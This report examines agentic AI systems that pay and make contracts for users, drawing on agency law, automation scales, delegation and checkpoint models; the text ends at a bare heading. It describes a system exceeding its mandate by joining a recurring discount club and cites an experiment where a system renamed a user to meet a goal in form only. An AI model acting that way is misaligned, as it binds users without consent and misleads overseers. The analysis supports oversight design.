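# When AI Systems Act and Make Contracts for Their Users

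## What an agentic AI system is, and three meanings of agency

An agentic AI system is software that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment account. It is usually built on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use agentic systems to write software and answer customers, and in the autumn of 2026 American consumers began to buy things with them in noticeable amounts. A purchase is a contract, so a system that can pay can leave its user, the person it works for, owing money to a seller on terms the user has never seen. In this report, the developer is the company that builds or runs the system, and the counterparty is the seller, website or other system that it deals with.

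These products are sold as "AI agents", which is confusing because "agent" means different things in different fields. In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for someone else. Philosophers who say that something has agency usually mean that it has aims of its own. Computer scientists mean much less than either. People arguing about who is "really" acting when software books a flight often switch between these senses, so it helps to look at a booking, and how the software makes it, before turning to the definitions.

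### A holiday for under $3,000

Suppose a user connects a payment account to an AI system and tells it to book a holiday for under $3,000. A few minutes later, the system has bought a package of flights and hotel for $2,700. The package is non-refundable, and during checkout the system also accepted a membership in the travel site's discount club, which renews at $120 a year until someone cancels it. The user learns about both from the confirmation email.

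Nothing in this story is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The price is under the limit, and it stays under with one year's membership added ($2,820) or two ($2,940), but goes over with a third ($3,060). The user never thought about whether the limit covered later years or only what left the account that day.

A language model alone could not have done any of this. As Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain, a model takes in text and puts out text: it can write an itinerary, but it cannot act on the world or respond when the world changes. The developer therefore wraps the model in an ordinary program, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, and the two run in a loop:

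1. The harness gives the model its input: the user's instruction, the developer's own standing instructions, and a description of each tool.
2. The model generates a plan, perhaps to check the calendar, search for packages, compare the cheapest few and pay. (Some systems skip this and go straight to a search.)
3. The model generates a tool call, which is a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its settings. The harness recognises the format and runs the tool.
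4. The results come back as text or as a picture of a web page. This is the observation, and the harness adds it to the model's earlier input.
5. The model runs again on the longer input and generates the next step: open a package, fill in a passenger's name, press a button. Steps 3 to 5 may repeat dozens of times.
6. The loop stops when the model generates a closing message with no tool call in it, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps or money. It also pauses wherever the developer has put a check-in, a point at which the user reviews or approves.

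Around step 5, the checkout page offered the membership, the offer became part of an observation, and the model generated a click that accepted it. The harness runs that click the same way it ran the click that picked the hotel, unless the developer has written a rule that treats recurring charges differently.

### Chatbots and standing orders

With a chatbot, the loop ends at the text. The chatbot may recommend the same $2,700 package, but a person then has to open the site, pass the line about refunds and press the button. Riedl and Desai think this blunts the harm that a text-only system can do, since a human being must interpret the output and act on it. (It blunts it only so far. People skip the line about refunds too.)

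Banks have long made payments with no person present when the money moves. Under a standing order, the customer has already fixed the payee, the amount and the date, whereas the customer of an agentic system leaves the content of the act open. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) locates the difference in the system's capacity to analyse new situations and "take previously undefined actions to achieve goals".

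An agentic system is useful because the user can leave details open. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper from the University of Michigan, describes an arrangement in which the human gives an end goal and some constraints and the system develops the means. Its example is the driverless taxi, which would be useless if the rider had to specify every turn. A user who wrote down the flight, the hotel, the cancellation terms and an answer to every box on the checkout page would have no surprises, but would have done most of the work of booking the holiday. Many arrangements fall between that extreme and a bare instruction, and they differ in who starts, chooses and completes the action.

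The means also vary from one run to the next. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, imagine two researchers who ask the same system to analyse "climate policy efficacy". One gets a report built around econometric models and the other gets one about political feasibility, because the system came across different journals. Mukherjee and Chang add that a system might use sources other than those the user specified, even against explicit guidance. Two users who type the same sentence about a holiday could likewise end up with different packages, perhaps only one of them with a membership, so nobody can predict the purchase from the instruction alone.

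### What users had such systems do in late 2026

Most public figures on agentic systems concern shopping, and many come from the payment processor Stripe. Its digital wallet, Link, lets a system pay without seeing the user's real card details. When Stripe opened Link to agentic systems, it gave the example of a system that watches for a free table at a popular restaurant and pays a deposit if one is required. Konrad (2026) reported in *Data* that about 200 such products, including Meta's assistant Muse, used Link by October 18, 2026. OpenAI announced its own personal assistants, "dots", on September 29, according to Bisaha (2026) in *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*.

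Spending through agentic systems over the Black Friday weekend reached 115 times its September 1 level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion, according to figures Stripe published on December 8 and summarised in FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Flights, travel and accommodation made up over 40% of spending in early and mid-November, so a holiday is a typical purchase. On Black Friday itself, retail goods made up 63%.

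It was also tiny. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, cites a New York Times report that systems placed $20 million of orders through Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe had processed $40 billion in total over the same days a year earlier, so the systems' share was roughly one dollar in two thousand. The two sets of figures are broadly consistent, since $20 million in four days is an annual rate of about $1.8 billion. The co-founder of a firm that tracks brands in AI models called the growth "definitely disappointing", but Stripe's head of economic research answered that the technology was three months old. China had moved earlier, and by May 2026 Alipay had announced more than 120 million transactions in one week through its AI payment service.

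Far more people use AI for shopping advice than let it pay for them. Bisaha reports a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of American shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's shopping. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. Some sellers block AI shopping systems. Amazon blocks those of other companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

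A person gave the final approval for many of the purchases that went through. When Muse began to pay through Link in September, the user approved each purchase in the chat window, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes the same rule for Link generally and a plan to let people set spending limits and choose when the system may act without further approval. OpenAI's Wallet, which Wahba dates to November, already lets a system complete a payment within limits that the customer sets. The $3,000 holiday is an example of this newer arrangement, in which the customer sets a limit instead of approving each purchase.

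### Three meanings of agency

In philosophy, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, on aims of one's own. According to Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, philosophers have long held that this capacity separates human beings from simpler life-forms and from machines. Psychologists use the word similarly, and also study the feeling of being the author of one's actions. By this standard, it matters a great deal where a goal came from. Mukherjee and Chang use an older definition by Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, under which an autonomous agent senses and acts on its environment "in pursuit of its own agenda", and they conclude that present systems fall short of it. The user supplies the goals and constraints. The system's behaviour comes from training that rewarded certain outcomes, and they find no conscious intention behind it. They allow,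 however, that some sub-goals arise from the system's own earlier outputs, which is roughly how a search for a holiday leads to a decision about a discount club.

Computer science uses a much less demanding definition of agency, based mostly on behaviour. Riedl and Desai define an AI agent as an artificial system that changes its surroundings under the guidance of an objective function (a measure of what counts as success). It repeatedly maps what it perceives to an action. A thermostat nearly meets this definition. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, whose 1995 survey Mukherjee and Chang cite, distinguished autonomy (operating without direct human intervention) from pro-activeness (taking the initiative towards a goal), which people often conflate. A standing order is autonomous but not pro-active. Riedl and Desai also point out that the objective may come from the user, the developer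 or both, so "the system's goal" may differ from the user's, even when no one would say that the software has aims of its own.

In law, agency is a relationship that two people have both agreed to. One of them, the legal agent, acts for the other, the principal, who has the right to control what the agent does. Riedl and Desai take this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the subject. The relationship is fiduciary, which means that the legal agent must act for the principal's benefit and not for private gain. Legal agency does not depend on intelligence or initiative. A clerk who simply follows orders is a legal agent, but a brilliant stranger who rearranges someone's affairs unasked is not, because that person never assented to it.

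Western University's *We the Doomers* describes a related model from economics, in which the principal starts the relationship and constrains an agent that has its own goals. Software fits the legal definition poorly because it does not agree to anything and, as Riedl and Desai note, fines and prison sentences cannot discipline it. Lawyers disagree about what should follow from this.

So a system can easily have agency in the computer scientist's sense but not in the other two. The system that booked the holiday pursued a goal, but the claim that it, and not the user, made the contract needs a separate argument.

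### Contracts and authority in outline

A contract normally forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. An offer is a proposal on definite terms that binds the party making it if the other agrees. On a shopping site, the customer's order is often the offer and the seller's confirmation is the acceptance, though the site's terms can change this.

Courts use an objective test to decide whether someone agreed. They ask what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood from the person's words and conduct, and they mostly ignore what the person privately meant. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man used the back of a restaurant bill to write out an agreement to sell his farm for $50,000. He later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. The travel site in the holiday example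 saw a completed form, a valid payment and an accepted membership, and it couldn't tell from these that no person had read the page.

When a human makes a contract for someone else, the legal question is whether they have authority, the power to bind that person. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions and includes whatever the legal agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The legal agent may reasonably choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. A legal agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

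Apparent authority protects the counterparty when the principal's own words or conduct lead it to reasonably believe that the legal agent may make the deal. If a firm gives an employee the title of purchasing manager but privately forbids any order above $1,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the cap can generally hold the firm to a normal order for $5,000. The employee's own assurances would not be enough, because the supplier's belief must trace back to the firm's words or conduct.

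If the user had sent a human assistant to book the holiday, a lawyer could apply these rules to each part of the booking. The price was within the instruction. The non-refundable terms might be too, since many cheap packages have them. The membership seems harder to justify as something the task required, though the travel site could still argue that it had reason to believe the assistant was allowed to accept it.

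### The reversal claim

Some writers hold that agentic AI reverses the relation between people and their tools, because the technology now initiates and completes actions that a person used to carry out. On this view, the user no longer acts but is the person on whose behalf, or to whom, things happen.

Others think the system is still a tool, though an elaborate one, and that the user who asked for the holiday is the one who booked it. Mukherjee and Chang take a position in between, describing a research system as "more than an amanuensis but less than a collaborator" (an amanuensis is a secretary who takes dictation). The holiday example gives some support to each view, because the user's one sentence started everything but only the system dealt with the membership.

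## Who starts, chooses and completes an action

People who make the reversal claim usually combine several claims. *Exploring Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a conference paper, describes a shift in agency towards systems that initiate actions, adapt to changing contexts, and set and pursue "cascading goals" with little human intervention. A system could do any one of these without the others. The software that booked the holiday adapted to what it found on the travel site, but it did nothing until the user typed a sentence. It therefore helps to divide an action into stages and ask who carries out each one.

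### Five stages of a purchase

A purchase begins with a goal, such as a holiday for under $3,000. Something then triggers the work and so determines when it starts. The next step is choosing the means, including the flights, the hotel, the refund terms and every box on the checkout page. The purchase is then executed by pressing the button or sending the payment. Finally, someone declares the job finished, though people who shop for themselves hardly notice this as a separate step.

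The table compares four arrangements. In the last one, the user told the system to look after the family's travel, and months later it books a trip that nobody had mentioned that day.

| Stage | Manual purchase | Standing order | Prompted system | System that starts unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | User | User, in advance | User | User in broad terms; system fills in the particular goal |
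| Trigger the work | User | The date | User's message | System, on its own assessment of the situation |
| Choose the means | User | User, in advance | System, within the user's limits | System, within the user's limits |
| Execute | User | Bank | System, sometimes after the user approves | System, sometimes after the user approves |
| Declare it finished | User | Bank, under the customer's terms | System, though the user can reopen the matter | System, if the user knows of the job at all |

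A machine starting or executing a payment isn't enough for a reversal, since hardly anyone would say that a standing order lets the bank's computer take over the customer's agency. The bigger change with a prompted system is in the third row, where the software takes over choosing the means.

The last row also matters because the software that did the job is what tells the user it is done. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment in a simulated workplace where a system could not find a particular user, so it renamed a different user to match, which met the goal in form only. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) argues that checking a result must mean comparing the actual state of things with the objective, since asking the same model whether it succeeded proves little. For the holiday, that could mean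 looking up the ticket in the airline's own records.

### How engineers grade automation

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, contains the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At the bottom the computer offers no help, and at the top it decides everything and ignores the human. The middle levels are the useful ones for shopping. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level six the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level seven the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards. A wallet that asks the user to approve each purchase is at level five, while buying the $3,000 holiday is closer to level seven.

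Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and executing. Each can be automated to a different degree. A price-comparison site automates most of the acquiring and analysing but leaves the decision and the purchase to the shopper, who probably has more control over the choice than someone reading one shop's catalogue. A single scale of automation hides this, because it suggests that every increase in automation reduces human control. They also observed that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a person who used to choose hotels now reviews the system's choice.

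The four functions describe how a person and a machine divide an existing task. None of them covers setting the goal or deciding to begin, so they can't show whether the reversal claim is right about who starts an action.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade systems by what is left for the user to do. They keep the model, the tools and the request the same throughout (the user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's role:

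1. As an operator, the user plans and runs the work, while the system suggests search queries or summarises a document on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user divides the work with the system and can edit or take over its part.
3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and direction while the system plans and does the research. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
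4. As an approver, the user hears from the system only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Their main argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can require approval for every step a very capable model takes, or let a system whose only tool is a calculator run all day without supervision. This weakens any version of the reversal claim in which "the technology" took over by becoming more capable. When a company replaces a wallet's approval of each purchase with a spending limit, and the user agrees, the model may stay the same.

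Feng and colleagues' proposed test fits this argument badly, though. They would give a system as little human help as possible, add more until it passes a set of tasks, and assign its level based on the help it needed. But the least help a system needs is surely a measure of its capability, not of how much freedom the developer has chosen to give it.

The user's role also doesn't show how much damage a system can do. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add a five-level scale for a system's reach, which runs from reasoning over text that the user supplies to actions that are hard to undo, with payments at the top. Whether someone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it, so a user's approval doesn't make a non-refundable package refundable. Safin and Balta think that reach should shrink as autonomy grows, because people have fewer chances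 to correct mistakes. They wrote mainly about public offices, and judged the combination of high reach and high autonomy the hardest to deploy. A wallet that pays without asking is already close to that combination, though a spending cap limits the damage.

Zhu and Cai reject ranking AI systems on a single scale of how agentic they are. They point out that "more agentic" can mean a stronger model, better software around it, a longer task or access to a more consequential environment, and that none of these implies the others. For example, a weak model can be given the password to a bank account.

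In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Joyce Chai and Peter Railton similarly describe a profile instead of a rank. They list seven capacities:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available options
- having goals and directing resources towards them
- estimating how well each option would serve those goals
- selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring it
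- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all of this without outside control

Starting work unasked is a poor sign of how advanced a system is. One example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, starts moving now and then to check the dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. Its overall profile is low, but it starts without being asked, whereas the far more sophisticated system that booked the holiday waited for a message.

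### Systems that start unasked

In *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* (2021), Baird and Maruping criticised their own field, information systems, for assuming that the human always acts first. Researchers had modelled software as a passive tool, unable to initiate action or to accept rights and responsibilities. Baird and Maruping argued that newer systems no longer wait for someone to use them, are not always subordinate to the person, and can take on tasks with ambiguous requirements. They proposed studying delegation instead of use, and included delegation by the system to the person. Their framework covers what each side has, what it prefers and what role it plays, and how the two appraise a task, distribute it and coordinate.

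They are right that software doesn't need a person to act first, as the vacuum cleaner shows. But their argument is about what researchers should assume, and it doesn't establish that systems usually do act first. Feng and colleagues define a user as a person or another AI system that makes a request, so even the highest level of their scale describes what happens after a request.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), Ferreira of Wyrde AI observes that an outside trigger still activates most current AI systems, typically a request, an event or a schedule. Ferreira asks what a system would need to decide for itself when to begin, and calls this the activation problem. Ferreira's theory separates three kinds of behaviour.

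Commanded behaviour carries out an instruction that comes from someone with authority over the system, tells it to act, and calls for action now. A line on a web page that reads "join our club today" is not a command, because it doesn't come from someone with that authority. Nor is a rule that the user set last spring, because it doesn't call for action now. In Ferreira's words, it "authorizes but does not command". Triggered behaviour follows automatically from a fixed condition, as when a thermostat reaches its threshold. Proactive behaviour starts without an instruction, after the system weighs the situation against its standing commitments.

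Ferreira describes the weighing as a gate. For each commitment relevant to the situation, the system computes a readiness, λ, and compares it with a threshold, ϑ. If λ is greater than ϑ, the system starts deciding what to do, and it may choose to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. The threshold generally rises when an action is risky or close to the limits of the system's permission, when the system is uncertain, or when interrupting the user would be disruptive. It falls when matters are urgent or when doing nothing could cause harm.

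Suppose the system that manages the family's travel finds a $2,700 package that expires in two hours. The deadline lowers the threshold and the refund terms raise it, so the system might pass the gate and then ask the user instead of paying. Ferreira notes the obvious weakness that hostile content can lower the threshold by exaggerating urgency. Travel sites already show countdown clocks and warnings that only two rooms are left.

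Ferreira's paper is pure theory. It specifies what a system should take into account when it computes readiness but gives no formula for doing so, and it reports no tests. It does make clear that a system can start unasked and still act under someone's permission. Ferreira calls this permission a mandate, an authorisation that sets out what the system may do for a person and that the person can revoke. (How long it should last is a further question.)

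### The user still supplies the aim

An obvious reply to the reversal claim is that the software looks for a holiday because a person wants one, and wants nothing itself. Miehling and colleagues make this point using the term "functional agency". A system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They describe this as autonomy in means, and distinguish it from the stronger autonomy of generating one's own ends. In their account of an agentic system, the human supplies and clarifies the task and authorises the actions that need approval. Chai and Railton describe the same division of labour, but only "for now", because the general idea of agency doesn't require the goal to come from outside.

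This reply seems right for the prompted holiday, but it gets weaker as the instruction gets broader. "A holiday for under $3,000" settles quite a lot, but "look after the family's travel" settles almost nothing, so the system has to come up with a narrower goal, such as a week in Lisbon in May. Most people would say that choosing Lisbon in May is the interesting part of deciding to go on holiday. The user can therefore supply the aim in every case and still decide less as the instructions get broader.

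The user's aim is harder to trace when a task passes through several systems. If the user's assistant asks a separate booking system to find the trip, the request comes from the assistant, and the booking system may never see the user's own words. Ferreira warns that context can shrink and permissions can change meaning as a task passes from one system to the next. For example, "Somewhere warm, and we can't change the dates" might reach the last system as "warm destination".

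The discount club doesn't fit the reply either. Nobody set out to join it. One could fairly call the membership a means to a cheap holiday if it lowered the price of the package. If it didn't, the user's aim explains why the system was on the checkout page but not why it accepted the offer. By Ferreira's definitions, an instruction covers only the behaviour that serves it, so in that case the user commanded the booking but not the membership.

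### The system keeps handing decisions back

Another reply is that these systems stop and ask. Safin and Balta distinguish two ways they do this. A checkpoint is a pause at a step someone chose in advance, and it happens however confident the system is. An escalation is a pause the system initiates, for example because the inputs contradict each other or the case is outside its permitted scope.

For the reversal claim the difference is important. With checkpoints, people decide which decisions come back to them. With escalation, the software decides that too. A rule to stop before any recurring charge would have caught the discount club. Escalation would have caught it only if the model had picked out a $120 membership as worth a question, and Feng and colleagues warn that systems may struggle to tell which actions are consequential. (The developer can't simply make the system ask about everything,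 since Safin and Balta expect frequent or vague questions to erode the user's trust.)

Even when a decision returns to the user, the user may not do much with it. Zhu and Cai caution against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, and against treating every human intervention as evidence that a system isn't agentic.

Economists have studied the same problem in companies. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss may have the right to reject any project a subordinate proposes. But if only the subordinate has studied the projects, the boss will usually approve the proposal for fear of picking something worse.

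Their model is simple enough to apply to the holiday. Put the user in the boss's place and the system in the subordinate's, and suppose that the user must approve every booking. Let *E* be the probability that the user becomes informed, meaning that they learn what each package is really worth to them, and let *e* be the same probability for the system. An informed user picks their own favourite, whatever the system proposed. An uninformed user approves the proposal of an informed system. The system therefore effectively decides when the user is uninformed and the system is informed, which has probability

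(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user rarely looks into the packages (*E* = 0.1) and a system nearly always does (*e* = 0.95). The system then effectively decides with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, even though the user has the right to refuse every time. The user effectively decides with probability 0.1. In the remaining 0.045, neither knows enough to choose and nobody books anything.

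Without the approval step, and with both probabilities unchanged, the system's choice goes through whenever the system is informed, which has probability 0.95. The approval step therefore reduces the system's share of the decisions only from 95% to 85.5% for this user. For a user who studies the options carefully, with *E* = 0.9, it reduces that share from 95% to 9.5%.

A user can lose real authority and still be better off. Suppose the system's favourite package is worth on average 80% as much to the user as their own informed choice. Aghion and Tirole call this share α and use it to measure how closely the two parties' interests agree. The inattentive user can then expect *E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α = 0.1 + 0.855 × 0.8 = 0.784 of the best possible result. Without the system they could expect 0.1, because an uninformed person in this model chooses nothing.

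The model also suggests why attention might fade. The user's gain from becoming informed is proportional to 1 − α*e*. With α at 0.8, this factor is 0.6 if the system is informed half the time but only 0.24 if it is informed 95% of the time. As the system improves, the user has less reason to read the details, so effective control can shift towards the software even though the user keeps the approval button. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency have a similar effect. A boss with many subordinates studies each proposal less, and a boss with little time before an opportunity expires is more likely to approve a proposal without examining it properly.

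These results depend on strong assumptions. Each party learns either everything or nothing, independently of what the other learns, and their interests agree enough that approving a proposal blindly is better than doing nothing. In the original model, *E* and *e* depend on how much effort each party chooses to make, and the subordinate makes an effort partly for private benefits such as career advancement. An AI system has no career, so its *e* mostly reflects what the developer built. α would fall if the developer earned a commission on certain packages.

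The model also leaves out that real shoppers are usually partly informed. Someone who glances at the price and dates before approving would notice a flight on the wrong day but overlook the discount club.

Aghion and Tirole mention an exception in which some options would leave the boss worse off than doing nothing, and the subordinate can prove which ones. An uninformed boss can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled those options out. Similarly, a user who doesn't want to compare forty hotels could still withhold approval until the system shows that the total contains no recurring charge. This takes far less attention than studying the packages, and it would have kept the user out of the club.

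They also consider letting the subordinate go ahead while the boss keeps the power to reverse the decision at some loss. The boss then reverses a decision only when the mistake does more harm than reversing it would. A wallet with a spending limit works roughly like this. The user might spend ten minutes cancelling a $120 membership, but will probably put up with a disappointing hotel if cancelling the $2,700 package brings no refund.

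### Which stages reverse

When a user prompts a system, the user sets the goal and starts the action, but the system chooses the means and carries them out. Requiring the user's approval gives the user back some of the choice, but only as much as the user's knowledge allows. The system also mostly declares the job finished, although a confirmation email or a bank statement gives the user grounds to reopen the matter. So for most current systems, the reversal claim is about right that the technology "completes" actions but wrong that it "initiates" them.

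A system that starts without being asked also decides when to act, and if its instructions are very broad, it decides part of the goal. The user still grants the standing permission and can withdraw it if the developer has provided a way to do so. The software doesn't need any legal status for this to happen, and the user may or may not feel a loss of control.

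## Handing over decisions for a limited period

A user can give a system a lot of freedom and still keep control in the long run if the freedom is temporary. People delegate to each other like this all the time. A house-sitter decides almost everything about a house for two weeks, but the owners are still in charge of it. Whether the same holds for an AI system depends on how the developer designs the handover, and especially on what ends it.

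### The terms of a temporary handover

Somebody, either the developer or the user, has to settle five things:

- the scope, meaning which actions and accounts the system may use (it may search travel sites and pay for one trip, say, but not read the user's work email)
- the start condition, which could be a message from the user, a date, or a fare that drops below $500
- the limits on time, money and steps
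- the events that return control to the user early, such as a failed payment or a charge that recurs
- revocation, the user's power to end the arrangement at any moment and for any reason

The instruction to book a holiday for under $3,000 covered few of these. It let the work start at once and set a spending limit, though an ambiguous one, as the discount club showed. It didn't set a deadline or name any event that should bring the user back into the decision. The payment account also stays connected after the booking unless someone disconnects it, so the system's access can outlast the task.

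*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, a paper on identity for AI systems, deals with this last problem. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties a system to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the system a permission for a set interval of time. When the interval ends, the permission lapses without anyone having to act. The owner can also revoke it sooner, for example if the system starts to behave maliciously. (The permission takes the form of a signed credential that other parties can check.)

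Automatic expiry is useful because people forget to revoke permissions. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, made a similar proposal when systems that could buy things were mostly hypothetical. It suggested that systems should periodically "time out" until a human reviews and reauthorises them, to prevent accidents in which a system runs unsupervised for much longer than anyone intended.

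When a user's permission expires, the system can't make new decisions, but the user may still be bound by earlier ones. If the permission had lasted ten minutes, the system could have joined the discount club in the ninth minute, and the club would still charge $120 every year.

### Options in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has had a precise description of temporary handovers since the 1990s. In the standard model, the program is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Every decision lasts one step. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added courses of action that can last for many steps, and called them options. An option has three parts:

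- *I*, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the policy, gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops in each state.

Once the option starts, π selects an action and the world moves to a new state *s*. The option then stops with probability β(*s*). If it doesn't, π selects the next action, and so on. When it does stop, whoever chose the option can choose again. One of their examples is an option for opening a door. It can start only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and it stops when the door is open.

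In the holiday example, the user chooses the option and the system carries it out. *I* contains the states in which the user has connected a payment account and asked for a trip. π is the language model together with the harness that runs its tool calls. The table gives β for some states the system might reach, first under the user's actual instruction and then with two extra rules.

| State | β in the original booking | β with two extra rules |
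|---|---|---|
| Comparing packages | 0 | 0 |
| Every package costs over $3,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkout page offers a recurring charge | 0 | 1 |
| Non-refundable package is ready for payment | 0 | 1 |
| Booking confirmed | 1 | 1 |

The extra rules don't change the policy. The same model searches the same sites, but the user regains control at the two points that caused the surprises.

The framework also gives the reversal claim a fairly exact meaning. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a user who directs every click has set β to 1 everywhere. In a complete and permanent reversal, β would be 0 in every state, because control would never return to the user. Real delegations fall somewhere between these two cases.

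In real systems, unlike in the table, β is between 0 and 1 in many states, because the loop often ends when the model generates a closing message. Suppose the chance of stopping is 2% at every step. The average run then lasts 50 steps, but the probability that a run is still going after 200 steps, four times the average, is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. This is a good reason to have a hard limit as well.

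Enforcing a hard limit requires a record of what has already happened. Sutton and colleagues point out that an option can't time out if its stopping rule depends only on the current state, because the current state doesn't show how long the option has been running. They therefore allow semi-Markov options, whose rules can use everything that has happened since the option started. A spending limit also requires this history, because a checkout page for $1,600 looks the same whether or not the system has already spent $1,600 elsewhere. The harness therefore has to keep a running total. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists thresholds and triggering events among the stopping rules that systems use.

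Sutton and colleagues also proved a theorem about stopping an option early. Let *Q*(*s*, *o*) be the expected future reward from continuing option *o* in state *s*, and let *V*(*s*) be the expected future reward from stopping there and choosing again. An agent that stops whenever *Q*(*s*, *o*) is less than *V*(*s*) does at least as well, from every state, as one that lets each option run until it would normally end. It does strictly better from any state that has some chance of leading to such an interruption, because each interruption replaces a continuation with something worth more.

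In a test of this approach, a program had to navigate to a goal by moving between seven landmarks. It took 600 steps when it had to finish each leg before starting the next. When it could abandon a leg early, it took a more direct path of 474 steps, close to the 425 steps of the best possible route.

For a holiday, this means the user should benefit from being able to call the system off. If a friend offers the user a free flat in Lisbon while the system is still comparing packages, stopping is worth more than continuing. But the theorem assumes that *Q* and *V* are correct and, in effect, that comparing them takes no effort. Sutton and colleagues call the improvement "nearly free", which is fair for a computer that has already calculated the values, but a person has to stop what they are doing to check.

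### How often to check in

How often should the user look, then? A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose a firm leaves a system running on a long data-processing job. Now and then the system gets stuck and burns money on computing until somebody notices. Let

- *c* be the cost of one check, in the user's time
- *r* be the number of errors per hour
- *L* be the cost of each error per hour until someone catches it
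- *T* be the number of hours between checks.

The checks cost *c*/*T* per hour. An error is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it runs for *T*/2 hours and costs *LT*/2. With *r* errors per hour, the total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2.

The first term falls as *T* grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rL*/2, to zero gives the best interval:

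*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*)).

If a check costs $2, an error occurs once every 20 hours (*r* = 0.05) and an undetected error costs $40 an hour, then *T* = √2, or about 1.4 hours. The total cost is about $2.83 an hour, split equally between checking and errors.

Because of the square root, the user doesn't need precise estimates. If errors become four times as common, the user should check only twice as often. If the user misjudges the numbers and checks at half the best interval, the total loss from checking and errors is only 25% above the minimum.

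The formula assumes that every check catches every error, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that each check catches an existing error with probability *p*. It then takes 1/*p* checks on average to catch it. The first comes after *T*/2 hours on average and each further one after another *T*, so the error runs for *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) hours. The best interval becomes

*T* = √(*c*/(*rL*(1/*p* − 1/2))).

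At *p* = 0.5 this is about 0.8 hours, and the total cost rises to about $4.90 an hour. So a user who checks carelessly needs to check more often and still ends up worse off.

This illustration is not a basis for setting actual time limits, partly because it assumes that each check gives the user an independent chance to notice the error. A user who overlooked a pre-ticked box once will probably overlook it again, in which case more checks of the same kind won't help much.

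In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a more detailed model for tasks with a known sequence of steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial systems on five tasks, including travel planning and processing invoices. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check. When the result was wrong, participants typically confirmed the error, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the system how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

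Zhou and colleagues assign a time to each of these stages and a probability of success to each step. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. If the user checks only at the end, small risks add up. When each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, at least one goes wrong in about 40% of runs, and the user may have to search all ten for the mistake. Unlike the hourly formula, the algorithm can space the checks unevenly, according to how risky and time-consuming the steps are.

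In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated system that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. With checkpoints from the model, they finished 13.54% faster on average than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred having the checkpoints. The experimenters had fixed the system's speed and accuracy in advance, so the result shows that well-placed checks help when someone already has decent estimates of the risks. The tasks also had clear right answers, which helped. In the earlier study, the system booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and participants sometimes missed this mistake because they couldn't tell whether it was one.

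### Acts that a later check cannot undo

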